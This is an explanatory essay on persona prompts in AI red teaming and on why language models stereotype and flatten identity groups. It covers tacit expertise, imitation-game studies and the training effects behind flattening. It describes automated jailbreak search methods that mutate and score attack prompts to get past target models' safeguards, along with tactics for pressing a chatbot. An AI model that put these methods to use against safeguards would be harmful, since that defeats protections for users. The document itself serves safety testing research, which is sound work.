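# Stereotyping and Narrowness in Persona-Conditioned Generation: Why Demographic and Lifestyle Personas Can Miss Real Human Expertise

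## What is a persona prompt, and why are personas used to test AI systems?

A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a language model, a computer program that produces text in response to text, to write as a described person. Developers use such prompts to simulate the people who might use a product. They also use them in safety testing, where one model writes the awkward or dangerous requests that various people might send to another. The description may run to one line or fill a page. Here is a short one:

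> You are Marta, 58, a bus driver in Leeds who grows vegetables. Write one question you would ask an online assistant this week.

Given Marta's description, a model will probably write a question about tomato blight, or perhaps an aching back, though the description mentions neither. The model fills in these details from patterns in its training text. A persona prompt is useful because of this; a tester who had to spell out each of Marta's concerns might as well write the questions without her. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a study of personas in safety testing, calls the description a "latent" specification, from which the model infers tone, motive and situation as it writes.

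A demographic persona mainly lists attributes such as age, sex, race, religion or wealth. A lifestyle persona mainly describes a daily role with its habits and interests, and an expert persona mainly describes professional knowledge or skill. Real persona files mix these types. One that Deng and colleagues wrote by hand describes Sarah D., a stay-at-home mother in Austin. It combines demographic attributes (her age, 34, and her race, religion, politics and household wealth) with lifestyle details (her two small children, her meal planning and the parenting podcasts she listens to).

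Their political strategist, Alex Donovan, counts as an expert persona because his description has only a few basic personal details and a long list of skills in persuasion and voter psychology. He is 35 and has "over two decades" of campaign experience, so he would have started before he was fifteen. The method does not require a persona's biography to be possible, and a persona file can list areas of expertise without including the knowledge itself.

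### Personas before language models

The idea of personas comes from product design. The software designer Alan Cooper popularized these fictional users in his 1999 book, *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. He had noticed that designers often had only a vague sense of their users and tended to imagine people like themselves. A character with a name, a job and goals would give them someone else to think about.

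Pruitt and Grudin (2003), in *Personas*, describe how Microsoft's product teams adopted this practice and based it on much more research. For the Windows operating system, 22 people spent about three months creating and validating six characters. They cut individual findings out of research reports, pinned them to a wall in related groups, and wrote each character's story from the groups. Footnotes in a "foundation document" linked each character's traits to the supporting data. Staff then visited real users who broadly matched a character to see whether the finer details matched too. Pruitt and Grudin wrote that they had still not quite reached their goal of basing every statement about a character on data.

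Testers used the characters too. A quality assurance engineer could test the software one day as Alan, a business owner, and another day as Laura. Pruitt and Grudin compared this with an older study of a software company, where two field support engineers had reportedly found more bugs than the whole quality control group by using the product as they imagined customers would. Pruitt and Grudin attributed this to the engineers' extensive experience with customers.

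The complaint that personas invite stereotyping is nearly as old as the method. A stereotype here is a generalisation about the traits of a social group, applied to an individual. By Pruitt and Grudin's account, Cooper would stereotype a character if that made the character more believable. Pruitt and Grudin thought that time would help, because a design team works with its characters for months and picks up nuances, much as viewers do with a long-running television series, where a predictable stereotype soon becomes boring.

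Turner and Turner (2011), in *Is stereotyping inevitable when designing with personas?*, were less hopeful. They pointed out that stereotypes save mental effort and operate even in people who would deny using them. They cited earlier work suggesting that stereotyping is more evident in personas based on designers' intuition than in those based on user data, and a warning that attempts at ethnic variety may produce characters with different skin colours and the same bland personality. But they allowed that a stereotype can be broadly accurate about a group. In that case, removing false statements from a persona would not be enough to remove the stereotype.

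A persona prompt comes without the old safeguards of research and long acquaintance. A developer can type a description of a bus driver in a minute, or have a model write it, without interviewing one. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 81 articles on design personas that involved generative AI. Of these, 45% contained no evaluation, and in some of the others the same model both produced the material and graded it. The review does not cover safety testing, so its figures describe a related practice. It also points out that a persona in design represents a group of users, whereas in language-model research the word usually means a role or personality that a chatbot adopts, such as "creative writer". A persona prompt for safety testing relies on both meanings, because the model adopts a role that the developer hopes represents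 real people.

### Red teaming by people and by machine

Red teaming means testing an AI system with inputs meant to bring out harmful or faulty behaviour. The term comes from American military exercises in which some of a force's own members played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, *When Testing AI Tests Us*, 2025). Computer security specialists borrowed the term, and AI developers borrowed it from them. A human red teamer writes to a model while posing as someone with bad intentions, tries to draw out a response it should not give, records what happened and how harmful it was, and then starts again. The AI company Anthropic published an early large collection of 38,961 such attempts with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

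Machines can do much of this work. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) set out a three-stage procedure in which one model writes test cases, the model under test (the target) responds to each, and a classifier picks out the harmful responses. Many later systems start from an existing request, called a seed prompt, and have a model rewrite it repeatedly to find a version that gets past the target's safeguards.

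Rainbow Teaming is the best example to follow step by step, since later persona methods build on its design. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, laid out a grid with ten risk categories along one side (criminal planning, self-harm and so on) and ten attack styles along the other (role play, misspellings, appeals to authority). Each of the 100 cells holds one attack prompt. A round of the search goes like this:

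1. The program draws a stored prompt, say from the cell for criminal planning by role play. It also picks a different cell to improve, say fraud by misspellings, and favours cells whose present prompts are weak.
2. A "mutator" model rewrites the prompt once for the new category and once for the new style. If the result is too close in wording to its parent, the program discards it.
3. The target model responds to the new prompt.
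4. A "judge" model compares this response with the response to the prompt already in the cell. Whichever prompt drew the more unsafe response keeps the place.

After 2,000 rounds against small models from 2023 and 2024, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% worked on two others.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps the two dimensions but lets each cell hold any number of prompts. The judge scores each new prompt by the probability that the target's response is unsafe, and every prompt that scores above a threshold (0.6 in the experiments) is added to the cell. Against one target model, the method collected 10,418 distinct prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The extra prompts still vary along the same two dimensions.

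### Attack success rate

The usual measure of such a system is its attack success rate, the share of attack prompts whose responses a judge counts as unsafe. If the judge marks 30 of 200 responses as unsafe, the rate is 15%. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found this measure in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed.

Both halves of the fraction depend on choices that the final percentage hides. Take the bottom half. Rainbow Teaming's rate covers only the prompts in the grid, after the search has thrown out the losers, and a count of every prompt tried along the way would presumably come out lower. Retries matter as well. In one of their experiments Samvelyan and colleagues generated four responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of the four was harmful. Suppose that each response to a prompt has an independent 10% chance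 of being harmful. The chance that at least one of four is harmful is then

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

so a rate of 10% becomes 34% with the same prompts, the same target and the same judge.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two attack methods with success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. These rates show that a judge counted more successes for one method in one set of trials. We can conclude that this method is better only if the two rates estimate comparable quantities, with the same definition of success and the same number of tries, and the judge applies that definition accurately.

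Automated judges often disagree. Wan and colleagues ran eight of them on identical outputs. For 520 responses from one Llama model, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave a success rate of 1.9%, OpenAI's moderation tool gave 7.7%, and a researcher who labelled the responses by hand found 5.0%. The moderation tool flagged 34 responses that the researcher did not count, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly to requests about bombs or weapons. People also disagree with each other. When Samvelyan and colleagues checked 100 prompts with their responses, human judges agreed with each other 83% of the time and with GPT-4 81% of the time.

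Comparing results with and without personas is more reliable if the judge and the counting rule stay the same. But a judge with a quirk like the moderation tool's could still favour one set of prompts, so a gain of two or three points deserves some suspicion.

### Why add a persona?

A cell such as "fraud by misspellings" specifies a topic and a trick but not who is making the request. Deng and colleagues added personas to RainbowPlus to fill this gap, which matters because the right response can depend on who is asking. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), tested how models respond to a user who has lost a loved one, a user who wants mental health advice and a user who expresses an intention to self-harm. A breezy list of tips might be harmless to most people but bad for any of these three. Varying the asker can also expose uneven treatment.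 If a model refuses a dangerous request in standard English but grants it when the wording suggests a rural retiree or a non-native speaker, a test with only one kind of asker would miss this defect.

Human testers could supply this variety themselves, but hiring annotators from diverse groups to write attack prompts is slow and expensive, as *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) notes. The work can also cause guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance, according to reports collected by Pendse and colleagues. They attribute this partly to role-playing, since red teamers have to help create disturbing material rather than just view it, as content moderators do. Not everyone suffers in this way, and the testers in Anthropic's study felt positive about their tasks. With generated personas, a model can do the unpleasant role-playing, though people may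 still have to read the results.

A more ambitious argument for personas starts from the testers' own backgrounds. Pendse and colleagues hold that effective red teaming depends on the tester's expertise, identity, and lived experience, meaning what someone knows from having been in a situation. Their paper assumes this rather than measuring it. If they are right, a team of similar people will overlook harms that others would spot, and a varied set of personas looks like a cheap way to widen the team.

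If background matters, it is presumably because people have learned which words insiders use, which requests would sound normal, and what tends to go wrong. A name, an age and an occupation convey almost none of this, so the model has to fill in the rest. It may fill in what a yoga instructor knows, or it may equally fill in what people who have never taught a class suppose yoga instructors are like. A tester who is also an outsider could have trouble telling the two apart. Deng and colleagues concede that their personas "can at times be fairly stereotypical". One of the 11 industry practitioners who tried their tool observed that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than its members speaking.

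## What do people with expertise or lived experience know that a description of them leaves out?

When testers ask for "expertise", they may want knowledge of a field (such as a pharmacist's knowledge of medicines), skill at finding a system's weaknesses whatever the topic, or lived experience. One person can have all three, but people learn them in different ways, and a persona prompt does not convey them equally well.

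Suppose a developer wants to test a chatbot that care workers might use, and writes this persona:

> You are Grace, 46, a carer on the night shift at a home for people with dementia.

A model will probably have Grace ask how to stay alert at 4 a.m., or how to calm a resident who wanders. A real carer in the same job might type "can i crush these in yoghurt" when a resident has spat out her tablets for the second time, the manager is asleep, and a call bell is ringing.

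A pharmacist would immediately see the danger of crushing the tablets, because some tablets release their drug slowly and crushing one can deliver the whole dose at once. The pharmacist could therefore judge whether the chatbot's response was safe, but might never have thought of the question. An experienced red teamer would know how to keep pressing the chatbot. If it recommended asking a pharmacist, the red teamer might claim that one had already agreed, or drop the subject and return to it five messages later. The carer supplies the question, written in haste and missing details, and also knows which responses would be useless. For example, advice to contact the prescriber in the morning may be correct but doesn't help much at 4 a.m.

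The model may already have much of the pharmacist's knowledge from its training text, but calling Grace a pharmacist would not guarantee that the model used it correctly. The red teamer's tactics can go into a list separate from the persona, as with the attack styles in Rainbow Teaming. To cover what the carer knows, a developer could add to the persona that Grace works alone and that residents often refuse their medicine, and the model might then come up with the yoghurt. But the developer would first have to learn these facts, most likely from a carer.

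### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Even a long description would leave out some of what a carer knows. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." We can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering, for a given angle of tilt, along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. They follow this rule without knowing it, and nobody learns to ride by memorising it.

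Tacit knowledge matters in more bookish work too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. They had detailed published instructions, but Collins (2020) recalls in *Interactional Imogen* that nobody got the laser to work without spending time with people who had already built one.

The carer can put only some of her knowledge into words. She may be able to tell from a resident's breathing that something is wrong without being able to say what she heard, whereas she could have told anyone who asked about the yoghurt question. An interview with her would probably bring out the yoghurt and miss the breathing. The chatbot doesn't hear the breathing either, but what she hears affects when she starts to worry and so what she types.

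### Does social position bring knowledge?

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and social scientists developed from the 1970s onwards, holds that a person's social position affects what they can know. In "The Feminist Standpoint" (1983), Nancy Hartsock argued from the division of labour that people who feed, clean and care for others come to understand parts of social life that those they serve can ignore. W. E. B. Du Bois had made a related point about race much earlier with his idea of double consciousness. In Collins's explanation of it, Black servants had to understand their white employers' world as well as their own to do the job, while the employers did not need to understand the servants' world. By the same reasoning, a night carer should know things about a care home that its owner does not.

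The usual objection to standpoint theory is that groups are internally divided. An agency carer on her first night in the building has the same job title as a colleague who has worked there for twenty years, and race, class and immigration status may divide them further. Membership also doesn't guarantee insight, because someone can live in a situation for years and still accept the official account of it. Hartsock allowed for this by holding that people have to achieve a standpoint through shared struggle and analysis, and do not get one automatically from their position. I think this answers the objection, but it makes the theory harder for testers to use, because demographic data alone cannot tell them who has achieved a standpoint.

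*Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) distinguishes groups from sets. A group has tacit understandings that a newcomer must acquire. People with brown hair are only a set, and anyone can pass as one of them by lying. Some lines in a demographic persona may describe only a set. There is probably little that all 34-year-olds know and no 36-year-olds know, so a developer can add many attributes like age without adding any knowledge.

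### Doing the thing and talking about it

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans think people can acquire insiders' knowledge without lived experience. If so, an outsider might be able to write a convincing carer, and it may be worth asking a model to try. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a thing such as building a detector or playing the violin, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as insiders do. A person can acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in insiders' conversation. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, insist that this takes far more than learning jargon. Someone with interactional expertise can make sound technical judgements, as the manager of a large scientific project must, or a sports coach who never played.

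Collins acquired his own expertise among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO. Barish reasoned that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, and that the full-size machine's 4-kilometre arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the larger machine would need. It had not. Barish agreed that a new arrangement could add noise, but he thought this would be a hard engineering problem and not a threat to the design. Collins had never built any part of a detector. Someone who had only read a good popular book could perhaps have followed Barish's argument, but would have struggled to think of Collins's question.

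A persona can be tested in a similar way. It is fairly easy to make Grace mention call bells, but much harder to make her ask what a carer would ask next. In Pruitt and Grudin's account, the support engineers who found bugs may have had interactional expertise in being a customer.

Collins and Evans also propose a bolder claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, that a person with enough immersion could in principle match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They offer it as a conjecture to provoke experiments, and admit that they did not really believe it when they set out to find where it failed.

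### The imitation game

Their main experimental method is the imitation game, adapted from the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to some group sends written questions to two hidden people. One is also a member and answers naturally, and the other pretends to be one. The pretender does well if the judge cannot tell which is which.

The early experiments tested colour blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note by ear. In one version, a judge with normal colour vision questioned someone else with normal colour vision and a colour-blind person pretending to have it. In the other, the judge was colour-blind and the pretender had normal colour vision. The perfect-pitch games followed the same plan. Collins and Evans expected pretenders to do better when they had spent their lives among the people they were imitating.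 This should favour colour-blind people, who hear others talk about colour every day, and people with perfect pitch, who live mostly among people without it.

In an account quoted by Mind Hacks in *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from colour perceivers. The original paper, *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), concluded that people well socialised in a group's language could pass as members, while people without that background could not. In a later experiment on blindness, reported by Collins (2016) in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time and sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time. These experiments had few participants, so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size.

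Collins also played the game himself. A physicist set seven technical questions, and nine other physicists compared Collins's answers with those of a real colleague. Seven of the nine could not tell who was who, and two picked Collins as the physicist. However, the rules banned mathematical questions, and the researchers edited out obvious signs of personal style. Collins had also spent most of a decade in intensive contact with the field, and few people who write personas have spent that long with the people they describe.

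#### Who deserves the credit, the pretender or the judge?

The sociologists Ribeiro and Lima objected that a lopsided result may reflect the judges' skill. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly assume they read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so a colour-blind judge can ask about traffic lights and see whether a pretender gives that explanation. Judges with normal colour vision have never had to think about what sets them apart, so they may not know what to ask. In their reply, *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016), Collins and Evans accept that all three players affect the outcome. But they point out that the traffic-light question depends on knowing how the other group thinks, and that a colour-blind pretender still has to produce plausible answers. Both points seem right to me, though neither shows how much of the gap came from the judges.

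In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) removed the judges' questions. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street at traffic lights, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges considered the 32 descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine.

The sample descriptions of crossing a road show how an insider's account differs from a competent guess. A sighted person pretending to be blind described listening for traffic, finding the button, waiting for the beeping signal and feeling for lines with a cane. A blind guide-dog user described lining up with the dog where the kerb straightens and making exaggerated movements so that turning drivers would notice. This person would also keep going if the lights changed halfway, because the drivers had already stopped and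 might move off behind anyone who turned back. The pretender's account contains no obvious mistake, and a developer who had never crossed a road blind might well accept it as a persona's answer.

The table shows the judges' sensitivity (d′), which is zero when they guess and rises as they get better at telling genuine accounts from pretence.

| Judges | Spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted |
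|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

If half the accounts are genuine and half are pretended, a judge with no bias towards either answer will be right a fraction Φ(d′/2) of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0.94 then means about 68% correct, and 0.44 means about 59%. So blind judges were better than other people at spotting a false account of blindness, but they still made many mistakes. The mobility specialists, who train blind people to get around, had a median of 13 years in the job. They scored between the other two groups, but their advantage over ordinary sighted judges was not statistically significant.

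Arsal and colleagues had predicted from the theory that blind pretenders would fool sighted judges, but the judges did better than chance, with a d′ of 0.67. Blind judges assessing sighted pretenders scored 0.94, and the margins of error overlapped. That is a much weaker asymmetry than 86% against 13%. The comparison is imperfect because these judges could not ask follow-up questions. The genuine blind accounts were also nearly twice as long as the sighted imitations (338 words against 184 on average), which may have helped judges identify some of the imitations.

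The less powerful group also does not always understand the other side better, although Du Bois's argument might lead us to expect that it would. Collins reported that in South Africa, white participants understood Black people much better than Black participants understood white people. He suggested that changing power relations may be involved but had no settled explanation. These results also compare groups, so a tester cannot use them to judge whether a particular volunteer has the insight the test needs.

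### What could a model learn from text?

Collins and Evans's distinction can be turned into an argument about language models:

1. People acquire contributory expertise in an activity by doing it.
2. A model trained on text has not done the activity. It has never lifted a resident or crossed a road.
3. So training on text does not give a model contributory expertise.
4. People can acquire interactional expertise through language alone, by long immersion in the talk of those who do the activity.
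5. A model's training text includes some of that talk.
6. So the most that a model could acquire from text is interactional expertise.

The conclusion sets an upper limit, and a model may fall well short of it. The second premise is also false for activities that consist of writing. A model that writes working software is doing what programmers do, and a model that writes attack prompts and learns from the results is practising red teaming. The limit therefore applies to the carer's knowledge of her job but not to the red teamer's skill.

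The fifth premise is weaker than it looks, because reading may be a poor substitute for immersion. Collins argues that people can acquire interactional expertise only if the insiders' talk exists and they have access to it. Soldiers often will not discuss the worst of the front line with people who were not there, and criminal gangs and the very rich have good reasons to keep outsiders away. Collins also notes that specialists ignore some journal papers that look like all the others, and an outsider who only reads the journals cannot tell which ones. In 2024 he still maintained that learning from the internet differs from socialisation, although he granted that newer models were becoming embedded in human language in a much more human-like way.

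Language may also carry some kinds of knowledge better than others. The Psychologist, a British magazine, described research in which blind and sighted people had a similar understanding of colour, but blind people agreed less about the usual colours of particular objects. A learner can also rely too heavily on familiar discussions. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) describes "overshadowing", in which a familiar discussion so dominates that models miss a small change to a question that makes the standard answer nonsensical. In the paper's experiment, people and models responded very differently to a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show, though the paper predicts that models will soon catch up on it. A model given a persona with one unusual detail could plausibly miss that detail in the same way, but the experiment did not test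 this.

An obvious objection to this argument is that insiders write a great deal. Blind people blog about their guide dogs, carers complain to each other in online forums, and old soldiers publish memoirs. A model can take in more of these accounts than any sociologist could hear in a lifetime. I find this a convincing answer to the claim that models have only outsiders' accounts to learn from. If the strong interactional hypothesis is right and reading can replace conversation, a model might in principle learn to pass as a carer.

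But this reply does not remove the limit, because reading about a night shift is not the same as working one. Insiders' writing also has gaps. Carers are more likely to post about the night when everything went wrong than about an ordinary one, and they have little reason to explain what every other carer knows. The way insiders talk also changes over time. Collins and Evans suspect that interactional expertise decays without continual contact with practitioners, although they say this idea needs testing. A model might likewise keep reproducing last year's terms and concerns until someone retrained it.

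Interactional expertise might be nearly enough for generating test prompts. Collins doubts that language can convey certain bodily experiences, such as giving birth or suffering torture, even to someone who could pass every imitation game about them. But a chatbot receives only words, so a persona that asked exactly what a carer would ask could do its job without having felt anything. The more practical difficulty is getting the model to use what it has learned from insiders. If it draws on outsiders' writing about carers instead, the result is misportrayal, meaning persona text that resembles what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say.

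## Why does a model answer a demographic label with a stereotype?

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) trace misportrayal and two other problems to how developers train and prompt language models. One is flattening, where persona text varies less than the answers of real group members. The other is essentialization, where a prompt presents an identity as a fixed trait that explains what someone thinks.

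Their evidence for flattening is strong, and later studies agree with it, but their explanation of flattening needs correcting. The evidence for misportrayal is less consistent and depends a good deal on the group and the question.

### How the study compared members, outsiders and models

Wang and colleagues chose 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including combinations such as "Black woman". For each identity, 100 Americans who had it answered questions as themselves, and 100 people who didn't have it answered as they imagined someone with that identity would, for a total of 3,200 participants.

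Four models then wrote 100 answers to each question under the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America." They were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2-Chat, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a version of Llama fine-tuned on data without the usual moralising responses. The runs were in July and August 2023, so the models are now more than three years old.

One question, which depended entirely on group membership, was what it is like to be a woman (or a Millennial, or a Black man) in American society today. Others were about political opinions, on topics where identity made the most difference in survey data. People also did annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic or rewriting a gloomy one in a positive tone.

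Everyone answered in their own words, which makes the answers realistic but hard to compare. The main method used Sentence-BERT, a program that converts texts into lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. Wang and colleagues first deleted phrases such as "as a woman", so that the label itself would not determine the result. For each model answer, they then found the closest answer by a member of the group and the closest imitation by an outsider, and tested which was nearer on average. Five other measures compared average distances, shared words, and positions on a five-point scale. Applying all six measures to four models gave 24 comparisons per question for each identity.

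### Misportrayal

On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons when they answered as a person with impaired vision, 16 as a non-binary person and 23 as a White person. The two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 of these for a non-binary person, 27 each for a person with impaired vision and a member of Generation Z, and 26 for a woman, but only 15 for a White person. The annotation tasks showed no such effect.

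For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" and said its views came from sounds and words. A sighted person asked to sound blind might well write this, but a blind person with an opinion about visas has little reason to bring up their sight.

The counts are less precise than they look. The six measures all use the same text, so they are not independent, and in many cases the members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly. Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight of the 32 sets of human answers and judged that 8 of the 100 outsiders who imitated women had used one, while none of the women had. For non-binary people, the figures were 6 outsiders and 2 members. A few chatbot-written imitations could be the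 closest match for many model answers, which would make the models look more like outsiders than they are. But more men than outsiders imitating men were judged to have used a chatbot, and the check did not cover the White and impaired-vision sets, where the effect on the first question was strongest.

#### Who wrote the text that mentions a group?

The proposed cause is that text rarely records who wrote it. Suppose, for illustration, that blind people write 1,000 posts and mention blindness in 50 of them, while sighted people write 100,000 posts and mention it in 200. Sighted people then wrote 80% of the posts that mention blindness. The other 950 posts by blind people, about immigration or football or tomatoes, don't indicate that their writers are blind. A model learns from all of these posts, but nothing in those 950 connects them to the word "blind" in a prompt.

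This could also explain the odd result for White people. White Americans seldom mention their own race because they tend to see it as the norm, so a text that says "White person" may well come from someone else. Other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

The explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues compared outputs and did not examine any training text. The task itself is another possible explanation. Members answered as themselves, while outsiders and models had to play a role, and someone playing a role tends to exaggerate the trait named in the instructions. Models might therefore resemble outsiders even if they had learned mostly from members.

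#### Names in place of labels

Authors' names appear beside their writing far more often than their race does, so Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names distinctive of a group, such as Darnell Pierre. The models' answers often moved part of the way toward those of real Black men and women, except in Llama-2's answers for Black men. Names made less difference for White men and women.

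This result would be expected if labels lead a model to text written by outsiders, but also if labels encourage it to perform, since a name doesn't specify which trait to perform. The wording of the instruction also changed, from speaking from a perspective to speaking "exactly like" the named person. Replacing labels with names can't work for every trait, since a surname doesn't indicate, for example, that someone is blind.

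Newer models also react more strongly to labels than to names. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, associate people's names with two varieties of Dutch. All seven linked Straattaal, a multi-ethnic variety, with names that suggest a migration background. When the prompts also named the ethnic categories and language varieties, the bias increased, approaching the maximum score in the larger models.

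#### Why annotation tasks may be different

Judging a message for toxicity gives people less room to express their identity. The missing effect there may also reflect models' ability to estimate how a group would rate a message. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to estimate what percentage of a gender group would find each of 120 online comments toxic. The correct figures came from at least 50 members of each group, who had rated the comments for themselves. For women's ratings, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

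The model had an advantage because its estimates varied little, while a single woman's rating is only one opinion among many. This makes models useful for estimating a group's average. But a persona set also needs the range of opinions within the group, which a model won't provide if it gives the average each time it plays a member.

### Flattening and the loss function

All four models gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and by nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. A real participant wrote that their case was "a bit complicated", because they identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them.

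Wang and colleagues attribute stereotyped answers to cross-entropy loss, the penalty a model learns to minimise when it predicts text. They argue that this loss rewards likely outputs and so discourages a range of answers. A small example shows that this explanation is incomplete.

Say that 60% of a group would give answer A, 30% answer B and 10% answer C. A model assigns these answers the probabilities a, b and c. Its average loss is

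−(0.6 ln a + 0.3 ln b + 0.1 ln c)

If the model matches the group exactly, with 60, 30 and 10%, the loss is about 0.90. If it favours the most common answer too heavily, with 78, 20 and 2%, the loss rises to 1.02. Putting almost all its probability on A would raise the loss much further, because each C answer would then add a very large loss. The loss is lowest only when the model matches the whole distribution. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses the same measure to grade predicted survey answers.

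Experiments support this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, does not inherently push models towards uniform output. Some models started out more varied than the target text, and fine-tuning could correct both too much and too little variety.

Cross-entropy loss trains a model to reproduce the mix of answers in its training text. If a thousand articles make the same point about pronouns and three blog posts make a different one, a model with a perfect loss will nearly always repeat the articles' point, even if few of the people the label describes would make it.

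#### Temperature

Text can also lose variety when a program generates it from a model's probabilities. The usual control is temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 it squares them, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
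|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

So a developer who runs personas at a low temperature will lose much of the minority opinion even from a perfectly matched model. However, Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so low temperature cannot explain their result.

They also tried to restore variety by raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 and then 1.4. It matched people in its share of unusual words and word pairs only at 1.4, where it was producing gibberish, and even then its answers varied less in meaning than people's did. The example above has only three possible answers, all sensible. At every step, a real model chooses among many thousands of word fragments, most of them wrong, and a high temperature makes the wrong ones more likely too.

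### What preference training adds

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to be helpful and safe, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, raters then compare pairs of responses, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Both penalize moving too far from the earlier model.

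Unlike cross-entropy, this objective does favour uniformity. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the ideal result:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The reward is a score for how much raters like a response, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the first. Under the standard model of preferences, their rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 10, the odds become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, so the model gives the first answer 98% of the time and the answer preferred by the other 40% of raters only 2% of the time.

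*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO over-represent majorities in this way. It notes that even if raters only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the ideal trained model will use that synonym nearly all the time.

Raters' preferences also contribute to stereotyping. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites research finding that people tend to prefer text that a model is already likely to produce, even when the alternative is equally correct. A familiar portrayal of a yoga instructor may therefore earn a slightly higher reward than an unusual one, and training then magnifies the difference.

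#### Where the variety goes

Other training stages also reduce variety, sometimes more than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the published intermediate versions of the Olmo 3 family of models. They generated 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the original text-prediction model's variety.

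| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Later reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy. This fits the argument above, because Think was trained to imitate a narrow set of examples from only two other models. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety. Instruct learned from a wider mixture and kept more of its variety until preference training.

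When Think wrote stories, its vocabulary became more varied while the variety of meaning fell by more than half, a loss that a tester who counted different words could easily miss. The experiment used small models and no personas, so its percentages do not apply to a commercial model playing a carer.

This helps explain Wizard Vicuna's flat answers. Wang and colleagues included the model to show that flattening occurs without the usual safety training. But it had still been fine-tuned, so its results cannot separate the effects of learning to predict web text from those of later training. Separating them would require asking the same questions of a model trained only to predict text.

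#### Can a persona prompt bring the other views back?

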